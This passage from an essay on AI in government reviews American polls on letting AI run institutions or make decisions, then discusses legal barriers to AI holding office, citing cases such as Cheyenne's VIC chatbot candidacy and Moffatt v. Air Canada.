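| control the world's largest militaries, in order to reduce deaths from war | 35% | 56% | 9% |

These figures probably overstate support. The first question followed a reminder that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, and the second followed a reminder that many are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. None of the questions mentioned a drawback. Rasmussen ran the poll with StoppingSocialism.com, whose operators may have welcomed an alarming result. Even so, more people opposed each proposal than supported it. On the first, 34 per cent were strongly opposed and 20 per cent were strongly in favour.

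A later poll found much firmer resistance. Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. By Teslo's account, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. At least 9 per cent therefore wanted humans to make all major decisions but did not reject the AI-run world, so the answers depend partly on how the question is put. The poll also found that 58 per cent would push a button to stop AI from advancing, which suggests that a proposal not to build superintelligence would do well in a vote. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, criticised an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. Although that criticism is of a different survey, it is a reason to check whether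 other pollsters find the same result.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports whether people would let AI make individual decisions. Its July 2026 online survey of 5,154 American adults used quotas and weighting in place of a random sample. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Far more would accept AI assistance, including 34 per cent for hiring and 26 per cent for parole decisions. A German experiment from 2020, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found a similar pattern in public administration. People saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers, and consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate.

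About eight in ten American adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Someone could hold that view and still favour an AI that runs the ministries and answers to parliament, so the finding is weaker evidence than it seems. The poll also found more concern about AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, which makes Rasmussen's figures a poor basis for predicting that support will grow as younger generations replace older ones.

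All these surveys measure what people would accept, which is de facto authority at most. Nobody in them was agreeing to anything.

### Whether the law lets an AI hold office

The law currently reserves public office for human beings in most cases. Albania's constitution does so for ministers, which is why Diella never formally became a minister. An American president must be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35. Company law is often similar. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, and a British company must have at least one director who is a natural person.

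These rules govern who holds the office, but they can't ensure that the holder makes the decisions. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC decide for him. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a person qualified to vote could be a candidate. Miller was qualified, so he stayed on the ballot. He lost badly. If he had won, he would have had the formal authority and VIC the real authority.

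Courts also look for a person or company to hold responsible. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and made the airline pay.

Legislatures could change the law to let an AI hold office, since legal persons don't have to be human. Companies can own property and pay fines, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. But directors act for a company, and two human guardians speak for the river. An AI in office might have nobody acting for it, no money to pay damages and no reason to fear prison. A law that let it govern would therefore have to specify who compensates the people it wrongs and who can remove it.
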